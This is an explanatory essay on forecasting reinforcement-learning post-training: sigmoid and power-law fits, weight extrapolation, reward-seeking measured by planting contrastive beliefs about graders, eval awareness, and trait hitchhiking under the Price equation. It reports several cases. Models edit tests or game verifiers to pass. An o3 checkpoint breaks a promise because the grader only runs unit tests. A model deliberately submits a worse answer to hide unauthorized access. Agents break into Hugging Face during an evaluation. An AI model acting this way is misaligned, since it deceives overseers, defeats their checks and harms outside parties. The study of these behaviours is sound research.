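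Suppose that *R*₀ = 0 and *B* = 1. One run has a ceiling of 60% and a *C*_mid of 10, and another has a ceiling of 90% and a *C*_mid of 15. The combination is 0.06 for both, and their pass rates are:

| Compute | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 30% | 36% |
| 100 | 55% | 78% |

At a compute of 1, the difference is about as large as the sampling noise in a test with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. At a compute of 100, it is 24 percentage points.

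Khatri and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting long stretches of training. Going by their constants, the data for their main forecasts ended at 3.1 times *C*_mid for the standard recipe, 3.8 times for Llama-4 Scout and 4.6 times for the longest run. By then, each model had made at least 90% of its gain. Their method can evidently locate a ceiling that a run has almost reached, but these forecasts are not evidence that it could locate one from the first tenth of a run.

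In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues estimate that determining the ceiling, *A*, for their larger models would take about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run. They instead chose a logarithmic formula, which doesn't require guessing the ceiling but can't be extended very far. For example, on the curve with a ceiling of 60%, the tangent at the midpoint rises by 35 points for each tenfold increase in compute. From the midpoint, the curve itself rises by 25 points over the first tenfold increase and only 5 over the second.

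### From small models to a large one

A law would be more useful if developers could calculate its constants for a model they had not trained yet. Gao and colleagues found that the constants in their law changed roughly logarithmically with the size of the reward model. They left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend.

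Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked for a similar relation in reinforcement learning on maths. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 problems, and repeated each configuration three times. For a model with *N* parameters, the share *L* of held-out problems that it got wrong followed

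ln *L* = −*k*(*N*) · ln *C* + *E*(*N*)

with a slope that levels off as models grow:

*k*(*N*) = *K*_max / (1 + *N*₀/*N*)

Tan and colleagues estimated *K*_max and *N*₀ from models with up to 32 billion parameters and used them to predict the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the models without instruction tuning, *K*_max was 0.152 and *N*₀ was 17.4 billion, which gives a slope of 0.122. Each tenfold increase in compute should therefore cut the largest model's errors by 25%, compared with 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They report that the predicted slope was close to the real one.

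This is a forecast for a model more than twice as large as any used in the fit, but the paper has no formula for *E*(*N*), which sets the height of the line. So a developer could predict the percentage by which a new model's errors will shrink, but would have to run the model to find out how many errors it makes.

The limit *K*_max is also uncertain, for much the same reason as the ceiling of a sigmoid. For the instruction-tuned models, the fit to smaller models gave *K*_max = 0.144 and *N*₀ = 28.3 billion, while a fit to early training steps gave 0.128 and 17.3 billion. Both pairs imply a slope of 0.103 at 72 billion parameters, but slopes of 0.139 and 0.125 at 720 billion. The Qwen2.5 family has no model that large to test these predictions on.

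In an appendix, Tan and colleagues try a more flexible formula, with an S-shaped curve for each model. When fitted to the first 30% of training, it forecast the rest well. However, the formula includes a constant for the amount of data at which a model has made half its possible gain, and this constant had no clear trend with model size. It was about 5,100 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 3,600 for the 32-billion one and 5,900 for the 72-billion one. To extend the formula to the largest model, they had to set two constants using that model's own results, so its close match to those results is much weaker evidence than a forecast from smaller models alone.

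They also repeated the main experiment with four Llama 3 models. The same formulas fitted very well (R² above 0.99), and they conclude that the law does not depend on the architecture. That may be true of the curve's shape, but the constants differ between Qwen and Llama. A tenfold increase in compute should cut the errors of the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 21% with the constants for instruction-tuned Qwen models, but by 14% with the constants for Llama. The high R² is less surprising than it looks, because each model gets its own *E*, which probably absorbs much of the difference between sizes.

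With the total amount of training fixed, repeating a small set of problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using more distinct problems, but at 100 repetitions the model overfitted.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues used their chess models to measure how pretraining changes the constants fitted to reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters on varying numbers of human games, then fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves. They then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. They fitted a line to each of 36 runs and tried to predict the line's height and slope from pretraining.

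After 10^20 arithmetic operations of reinforcement learning, a simple function of pretraining loss accounted for 98% of the variation in pass rates on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. The same kind of function accounted for only 70% of the variation just before reinforcement learning. The loss therefore predicted performance better after reinforcement learning than before it, the opposite of what someone might expect if each stage of training simply added more unpredictability.

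This may be because the height comes from a line through many measurements, which smooths out noise, whereas the earlier pass rate is a single measurement. Fine-tuning may also have added noise. The researchers had mistakenly left out an adjustment that helps models handle longer sequences, so the models had to adapt during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may have evened out the resulting differences.

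The slope depended mainly on the amount of pretraining data and less on model size. Models pretrained on more games improved faster, but this relation did not hold on easy puzzles, where the strongest models were already close to their ceilings.

To test the law on new sizes, Shen and colleagues left out all the runs of one size, refitted everything and predicted the missing runs. The typical (root-mean-square) errors were:

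| Size left out | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.3 |
| 50 million | 1.6 |
| 200 million | 1.7 |
| 680 million | 4.8 |

Only the last row is a prediction for a model larger than all the others, and its error is about three times as large. The researchers sensibly treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect for still larger models. Predictions for two sizes inside the range, 32 and 410 million, had a typical error of 2.3 points.

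The law predicts a run's overall level of performance better than its improvement during training. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from only its model size and amount of pretraining data, the typical error was 1.9 points. But for the median run, the forecast fitted worse than a flat line at the run's own average (R² of −0.86). The researchers fairly point out that some runs were nearly flat, so even tiny errors produce a very negative R². The flat line also relies on an average that no forecaster would know beforehand. Still, a developer deciding whether more reinforcement learning is worth the compute mostly wants to know how much the run will improve.

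Pretraining also affected the ceiling. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate it, and their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% depending on how much pretraining the model had received. Pretraining loss accounted for 90% of this variation.

Chess is very different from the tasks of a commercial language model, so Shen and colleagues ran a smaller check on maths. They took 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved after between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and put each through the later stages of training. As with chess, versions with lower pretraining loss performed better after reinforcement learning, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. All 14 versions came from one pretraining run and were the same size, so the check supports the general pattern but does not test the effect of model size on maths.

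This work answers part of the sceptics' objection about stages, because it gives a law for a later stage and describes how an earlier stage sets that law's constants. However, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning recipes stayed the same. A developer with four stages of reinforcement learning would need similar relations between the stages.

### Extrapolating the weights

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the trained model's parameters, or weights, rather than its performance curve. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. The update to a matrix is its values after training minus its values before. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the update into simple pieces, ordered by size. Within a piece, every row is a multiple of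 the same row, so a piece with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns takes about 8,000 numbers to describe, instead of 16 million.

Cai and colleagues kept only the largest piece of each update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the original model. The resulting models averaged 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. This did not work for models trained on examples or on another model's answers, whose updates were 10 to 100 times larger and less concentrated in a single piece.

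The largest piece also changed in a nearly straight line during training, so the researchers tried to forecast it. They took several early versions of a model, fitted a linear relation between the piece and accuracy on a maths benchmark, and solved for the piece that corresponded to their target accuracy. They tested this on Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its variant DAPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent.

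| Algorithm | After 10% of training | Forecast from 10% | After 40% | Forecast from 40% | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.9 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

Cai and colleagues emphasize that the forecasts from 40% of training kept about 96% or more of the final accuracy, but the RLOO model already had 91% of it without any forecast. A stricter measure is the share of the remaining gain that the forecast captured. From 40% of training, this was 99% for DAPO, 66% for GRPO and 47% for RLOO, and from 10% it was between 33% and 46%. The results varied between benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, the forecast raised the RLOO model's accuracy from 16.7% to only 17.9%, while full training raised it to 27.5%.

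This may not be a pure forecast. The paper describes the accuracies in the linear relation as "relative", which it defines elsewhere as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. If the word means the same here, the method requires the final score before training has finished.

Even so, the approach has an advantage over every curve in this debate, because it produces a model that people can run. They could test the forecast model on anything, including tasks unrelated to the reward, although the researchers tested it only on maths and science questions. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why the updates are so simple, and that the method depends on the reinforcement learning being stable. The method also needs the early part of the run it forecasts, so it cannot help anyone choose a recipe before the run starts.

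### When the recipe changes

Khatri and colleagues changed the batch size between two otherwise similar runs, which gives a simple test of the entropy law. Entropy followed nearly the same downward path at each step in both runs, but the run with the larger batch did much better on a separate maths competition test at every stage, so the law cannot fit both runs with a single pair of constants.

A sigmoid still fit after the same change, but with different constants. The larger batch more than quadrupled *C*_mid and raised the ceiling. If both runs start at a pass rate of 30%, someone using the smaller batch's constants would expect the larger-batch run to reach 59% after 10,000 GPU-hours, but its own curve reaches only 46% by then.

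An optimist can reply that refitting is normal in engineering. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance, but the constant differs between springs, so an engineer hangs one weight on a new spring, measures the stretch, and can then predict how far other weights will stretch it. Khatri and colleagues built their method for this sort of use, since their main aim was to compare recipes rather than to predict the results of a fixed one. Refitting is also fairly quick, and manageable even if developers replace their recipes every few months, since the 8,000 GPU-hours used to fit the standard recipe take about four days on 80 GPUs.

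But engineers can also calculate a spring's stiffness before anyone makes it, from the metal, the thickness of the wire and the dimensions of the coil. No one can do this for a training recipe. The formulas of Tan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues are a start, because they derive some constants from model size or pretraining, but both assume that the reinforcement learning recipe stays the same. With a law that must be refitted for every recipe, a developer can predict how a run is likely to end once it is well under way, but can learn little about the next recipe, which is what matters to someone worried about future models.

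The optimist's reply is enough for a developer who can try both of two recipes, but the sceptic's objection still stands for anyone who needs a forecast before training begins. The objection would be much weaker if researchers published predicted values of *A*, *B* and *C*_mid for a substantially new recipe before anyone had trained with it, and the resulting curve was close to the prediction.

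## Do models with the same score behave the same?

Very different policies can have the same pass rate, so even if researchers could forecast the pass rate of every new recipe before training, they might still know little about how the resulting model behaves.

### One average, many policies

Suppose a coding model can solve a problem, edit the tests so that any code passes, or fail. The first two earn a reward of 1, and failing earns 0. If a sigmoid correctly predicts a pass rate of 60%, we know only that the model solves or cheats on 60% of the problems. It could solve all of those, cheat on all of them, or do some of each.

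Choosing between these possibilities requires an assumption about training. One possible assumption is that reinforcement learning moves the policy no further, in KL divergence, than it must to reach the new score. If the model starts out solving 20% of problems, cheating on 1% and failing on 79%, the closest policy with a 60% pass rate multiplies the solving and cheating rates by 60/21, so it solves 57.1% and cheats on 2.9%.

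That is a definite forecast of a cheating rate, but only the 60% comes from the sigmoid. The rest depends on the premise, which could easily be false. Training might spread cheating between problems faster than it spreads the skill of solving them, because the same edit to the tests might work on every problem, while a solution usually works on only one.

Testing on more problems of the same kind may not distinguish two policies, because they can respond identically to all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which other researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. An agent that had learned to head for the coin would have earned the same reward as long as the coin stayed there.

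A score rules out some behaviour. For example, a model that passes 95% of its tests can't be refusing 10% of them. But the behaviour that worries people most is often rare or compatible with a high score.

### The law that comes closest

The overoptimization law comes closer than the other fitted laws to describing how a model tends to behave, because the gap between proxy and gold reward measures how much a policy exploits flaws in its reward model. The gap does not identify the flaws or how the policy exploits them.

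Two policies could both have a proxy reward of 1.5 and a gold reward of 0.5, even if one pads its answers and the other invents sources to make its answers look well researched. The scaling law does not distinguish between them, although invented sources mislead readers while padding only wastes their time. A new reward model that no longer favours length would remove the reason for padding but would not address the invented sources.

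Models with the same score can also behave differently when a program does the scoring. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes tasks in which models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained on checkable rewards instead listed each example's label, and the checker accepted the lists because it tested only whether the labels were right. If 2, 4 and 6 are labelled "yes" and 3 and 5 "no", the answers "even numbers are yes" and "2, 4 and 6 are yes" would earn the same reward, but only the first applies to 8. A researcher could tell the two apart by testing new numbers, but would first have to suspect this flaw.

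### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked more directly for a disposition, called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on what it believes its grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, as one of the researchers explains in a post (Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*). A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader. A language model that decides not to rig its unit tests because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it does exactly what its developers intended. No score on that task could distinguish it from a model that never considered rigging the tests.

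The two models could act differently when it appeared that nobody was grading them or that the grader was easy to fool. Meinke gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

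Researchers can test for reward-seeking by writing in the prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another. This sometimes works. When researchers asked one OpenAI model for a random odd number, it returned 4 because a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. But capable models often recognize such prompts as tests. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that, so counting only its choices would have made it look loyal to users.

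Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training:

1. They wrote descriptions of a fictional world in which two authorities disagree. For instance, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops.
2. A language model expanded each authority's description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. The documents covered what the authority prefers but never how AI models behave, so that a model trained on them would have no behaviour to imitate.
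3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

The same researchers' shorter account for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

grader gap = rate(grader wants *f*, other wants not-*f*) − rate(grader wants not-*f*, other wants *f*)

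where each rate is how often the model's work has the feature *f*. If comprehensions appear in 90% of one copy's programs and 30% of the other's, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

Early trials described only one authority, and models tended to assume that the authority they cared about shared the preference in the documents. A model that wrote comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please its users. The documents now include a second authority and put the grader and the users in open conflict, which rules out that explanation.

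To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model had.

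Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models for a further test. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in its version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In its version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood's independent impression was that its gpt-oss-120b had come to seek reward more strongly than its Kimi K2.5.

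### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The four authorities form six pairs, each with two directions, so the three style choices required 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint.

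Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later model had not simply become more suggestible. The growth was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks, and results on the other two were mixed.

A program's style of quotation marks matters little, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

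| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference between the two gaps. The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. In one attempt, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then concluded that the grader would only run the unit tests, and broke the promise. The researchers say they picked their sample transcripts for effect. A second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, also gave a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

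Simpler measurements would have missed most of this difference. In a separate set of tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints behaved almost identically, reasoning openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and taking actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The difference appeared when researchers changed what the models believed and observed what else changed.

Each figure in the table is still an average over a fixed set of tasks, but the difference between two figures gives some idea of what the behaviour depends on, which a single figure cannot. A tester who saw only the 9% rate for the late checkpoint would have thought the model fairly honest.

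### Other ways to read the result

In the promise test, the late checkpoint usually gave up on the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that only cared about finishing would have used the forbidden tool under either belief about the grader. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that o3 was never interested in graders and simply had a strong drive to finish its tasks. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* suggests something like this idea. The commenter also doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, which the test doesn't address.

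A reader of the LessWrong post *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggested that the models may have had little reason to take company leaders with firm views on quotation marks seriously, because such leaders are rather implausible. This objection is weaker for the promise test, since a company could well demand honesty. The reader also wondered whether safety training would restore the developer's authority. It might, but gpt-oss-120b had received safety training and still leaned towards the grader.

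The same reader quoted Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In an experiment it describes, Anthropic suppressed the models' internal representation of being graded. This mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and serious misbehaviour did not increase noticeably. So a model can be aware of its grader without most of its good behaviour depending on that awareness.

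Højmark and colleagues' conclusions also depend on the documents changing only the intended beliefs, which is not quite the case. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they primed the model for honesty in general. Comparing the two copies removes side effects they share, but not those that differ between them. The researchers did not broadly compare the models' other behaviour before and after fine-tuning.

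The trend over training is also far from a scaling law. It consists of four checkpoints from one run for coding style, and two for honesty. Many curves could fit so few points, and nobody has used such a curve to predict the grader gap of a later checkpoint.

### A null result on Olmo 3

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on o3's private checkpoints, so *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried it on Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published copies of the model from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not replicate. The attempt was a project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety, and vigji published the code, training documents, fine-tuned weights and every test output.

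The simplest explanation is that Olmo 3's training did not make it a reward-seeker. OpenAI very likely trained o3, a frontier reasoning model, with far more reinforcement learning and on a wider range of tasks. If reward-seeking spreads because it increases reward in many different environments, as Højmark and colleagues suggest, a smaller run would probably produce less of it.

The models had also been trained differently before reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 had already gone through preference training with DPO, which may have affected whose wishes it followed. The comparisons also differed slightly, since vigji compared the model before and after a whole training stage, while Højmark and colleagues followed checkpoints within one.

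Or the method may have failed. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training settings many times before getting reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean a poor setup. Their own models did not always recall the planted beliefs while working on a task. Vigji fine-tuned small sets of added weights, called adapters, whereas the o3 experiments changed all the weights. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the experiments on gpt-oss-120b also used adapters and found large gaps.

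One could distinguish between these explanations by training a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader and applying the same documents to it. If the method detected this disposition, the null result would be good evidence about Olmo 3; otherwise, it would mainly be evidence about the method.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack its reward during reinforcement learning and became misaligned in other ways too. The model had first been trained on synthetic documents, so the result shows that this can happen to an Olmo model under special conditions but doesn't show what happened in the standard run.

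Two days after vigji's post, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That may be true of the leading companies' models, but Olmo 3 is a possible exception, and one positive and one negative result are too few to explain the difference. For now, a forecaster who knows only that a model has had reinforcement learning and that its scores went up can't reliably predict whether it has become more reward-seeking.

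### Scores that mislead

A model can also lower its score to hide cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Someone who saw only the score would have had little reason to suspect cheating.

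Safety tests have a related weakness, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* builds on work by the UK AI Security Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire, which compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version remarked roughly twice as often that it might be in a test, and this awareness made models look safer than they were. A safety score could therefore rise during training without any change in how the model treats ordinary users.

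The awareness also rose and fell between training stages. On five safety benchmarks, it was around 1% during pretraining, rose substantially when the developers fine-tuned the model on examples, collapsed during DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning. Extending the trend from one stage into the next would often have predicted the wrong direction.

### Sixty runs from one starting point

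Some of the differences between trained models come from chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards it chose itself. After each answer, Zhong asked the model what reward, from 0 to 9, it wanted to give itself or thought the answer deserved, without setting any criteria.

There were 60 runs of 600 steps, 30 with each version of the question. All started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts were about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings or how it saw the risks of AI.

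The runs produced very different models. One declared its love for the universe, another became a Party loyalist and another wrote hyphenated word salad. One had learned to get high ratings by announcing that its answer was a complete draft worth full marks. Before training, the model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, and always denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions gave their name as Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China, and many claimed feelings or consciousness. Many had also started to answer "yes" to almost any question, which makes the claims about feelings hard to interpret.

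When a model rates its own answers, a chance event early in a run could have large effects. GRPO reinforces whichever of 16 answers happens to be rated higher than the others, and the updated model then rates the next batch. Without an outside standard, nothing pulls diverging runs back together. Even if two runs reached the same average self-rating, say 8.9, no one could tell from that number which model was the loyalist.

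Zhong calls this "mostly a toy project", and it is an extreme case. A reward for correct answers has the same content in every run, so it restricts what training can produce much more tightly. But it leaves out many things, such as how the model describes itself or whether it keeps promises, and chance could still affect those. A useful check would be to repeat an ordinary maths or code run 60 times and compare the models' dispositions as well as their scores, though this would be very expensive for a large model.

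### Traits that change in an orderly way

Dispositions can still be predictable. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to forecast how DPO would change the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expresses. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset, then calculated how far that difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. They used a dot product, which is large when two lists of numbers point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. If the preferred answers lean towards a value more than the rejected ones do, training on them should strengthen it.

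These estimates used only the dataset, without a training run. Their rank correlation with the actual changes was 0.741, so the method does much better than guessing, at least for this model. In principle, it can also detect harmful side effects, since safety-related values became stronger during fine-tuning on examples and weaker during DPO.

This counts against the sceptics' claim that nobody can predict what post-training does to a model's values. But a rank correlation measures the order of the changes and not their size, so a forecast could score well and still be badly wrong about how much a value would shift. DPO is also easier to forecast than reinforcement learning, because the whole dataset exists before training starts and a forecaster does not have to predict the data too.

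OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026) reports that traits trained with reinforcement learning spread in an orderly way. This is encouraging for developers who know which traits they want and can reward them. It is less reassuring about side effects when the reward covers only code or maths and nobody has chosen what else the model will learn.

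The reward-seeking study also contains a small success of this kind. After seeing the grader gap grow for choices such as quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues expected the late checkpoint's honesty to depend more on the grader too, and it did. They reported this expectation together with the result, however, and predicted only the direction of the change. Still, if a model's use of quotation marks does help predict how it handles promises, researchers could learn something about dangerous dispositions from tests that are easy and harmless to run. Someone could try this on a new model by measuring its grader gap on coding style, publishing a predicted range for its gap on promises, and only then running the promise test.

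## Equations for how traits change in training

Some researchers no longer expect score curves to reveal models' dispositions, and are looking for laws about the dispositions themselves. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the organisation's first priority is to learn how trends in training shape behaviour. Tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, now come second because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

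*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes the same gap for agents that learn one task after another. These agents often pursue unintended goals in new environments, and researchers have no principled way to predict their behaviour there from their training history. Brown and Young studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in.

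To write an equation for a disposition, researchers first turn it into a trait by choosing a rule that scores each response for that disposition. They can then ask how the average score changes with each training step.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published a formula for how the average value of any trait in a population changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the same formula describes a training step, with responses in place of animals.

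Let *s* be the trait score of a response and *T* the average score over everything the model might answer. A training step changes the probability of each response, and ω is the new probability divided by the old one. The derivation is short:

1. After the step, the average is the sum of each response's new probability times its new score, *s* + Δ*s*.
2. Each new probability is the old one times ω, so the new average is E[ω*s*] + E[ωΔ*s*], where E is an average that uses the old probabilities.
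3. The old average was E[*s*]. Since the new probabilities add up to 1, the average of ω is 1, and E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] is therefore the covariance of ω and *s*.

The change in the trait is

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ωΔ*s*]

The first term, selection, is positive when high-scoring responses gain probability. The second, transmission, covers changes in the scores of individual responses. For a trait scored from the text alone, such as flattery, transmission is zero because the same text always gets the same score. It may not be zero for a trait measured in the model's internal activity, since training can change how the model represents the same text.

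Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for answering a maths question correctly, and its average reward is 0.3. The trait is flattering the user, which doesn't affect the reward. For simplicity, let the update multiply each response's probability by 1 plus that response's reward minus the average reward.

| Response | Flattery (*s*) | Old probability | ω | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, flattering | 1 | 20% | 1.7 | 34% |
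| Right, plain | 0 | 10% | 1.7 | 17% |
| Wrong, flattering | 1 | 30% | 0.7 | 21% |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 40% | 0.7 | 28% |

The average of ω*s* is 0.34 + 0.21 = 0.55 and the old trait level is 0.50, so the covariance is 0.05. Flattery rises from 50% to 55% of responses because 40% of the flattering answers were right, compared with only 20% of the plain ones.

Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also had foxes with floppy ears and spotted coats.

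A possible remedy, based on these equations, is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that shows an unwanted trait. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the effect exactly, because flattering and plain answers would then receive the same average reward. But the flattery score would become part of the proxy reward, and the model could learn kinds of flattery that the scorer doesn't detect.

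### A model that learned to follow hints

In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in the control runs, each prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions, which the model answered eight times each.

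To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model two versions of each of 512 separate questions, with a different wrong hint in each version. They recorded how much more often the model chose a given wrong option when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed to another. A model that always follows the hint scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. Using two versions ensures that a model that favours option B regardless of the hint also scores 0.

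Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The effect was close to zero for the control group and for models whose hints were right 10% or 25% of the time. The Price equation accounted for these changes well. When the researchers added up the estimated covariances over a whole run, the average result in every condition was within 0.033 of the change they measured directly.

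Reward can explain this pattern. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is twice as good. The model could write at most 16 tokens, which left little room to work out a sum, so copying a decent hint was an easy way to get more reward.

The trait is also a slightly odd hitchhiker, because copying hints earned reward in training, whereas a fox's floppy ears did nothing to make it tame. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward function does not explicitly target it, so the label covers useful shortcuts as well as traits that merely accompany good answers. Someone trying to prevent the trait would want to know which kind it was. Better arithmetic might make a shortcut unnecessary, but a trait that merely accompanied good answers could remain for as long as it happened to do so.

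In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. Answers could also have a pure passenger, a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, though the reward was the same in both cases. It could not appear if no answer had it at the start.

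### Traits inside the network

The third experiment tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with 2 billion parameters, as it learned to solve school maths problems. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features. Before training, Soubki and colleagues chose 15 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features: the five most positively correlated with right answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation.

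At first they trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so that a given response would always produce the same reading and transmission would be zero. Over 20 updates, the features that went with right answers generally became stronger and those that went with wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but the share of right answers kept rising long after that, from an average of 16% in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. For individual updates, the estimated changes correlated at 0.98 with the measured ones.

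When the researchers trained every layer, the average size of the transmission term was 55% of the observed change for the five positively correlated features but only 2% for the five negatively correlated ones. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised the level of one feature by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by 0.15, for a net fall of about 0.05. An auditor who saw only the fall would have missed that training was making responses with this feature more common.

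The covariance is also less reliable in this case because it is estimated from responses sampled before the update, and a handful of them get very large weights when the policy has moved a long way. Across the first three updates, the 512 samples carried about as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues repeated the measurement with fresh responses from both versions of the model and found the same signs, but some sizes differed.

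### An identity does not forecast

The close fits are weaker evidence of a law than they look. The Price equation follows from the definitions of an average and a ratio, so it is true of any update to any model, and no experiment could have refuted it. The experiments tested only whether its two terms can be estimated from a few hundred or a thousand samples, which is useful to know.

ω is the ratio of new to old probability, so nobody can calculate it until the update is over. By then, anyone could measure the trait directly by sampling from the new model. The equation therefore explains a change by dividing it into parts, but forecasting the change requires another method.

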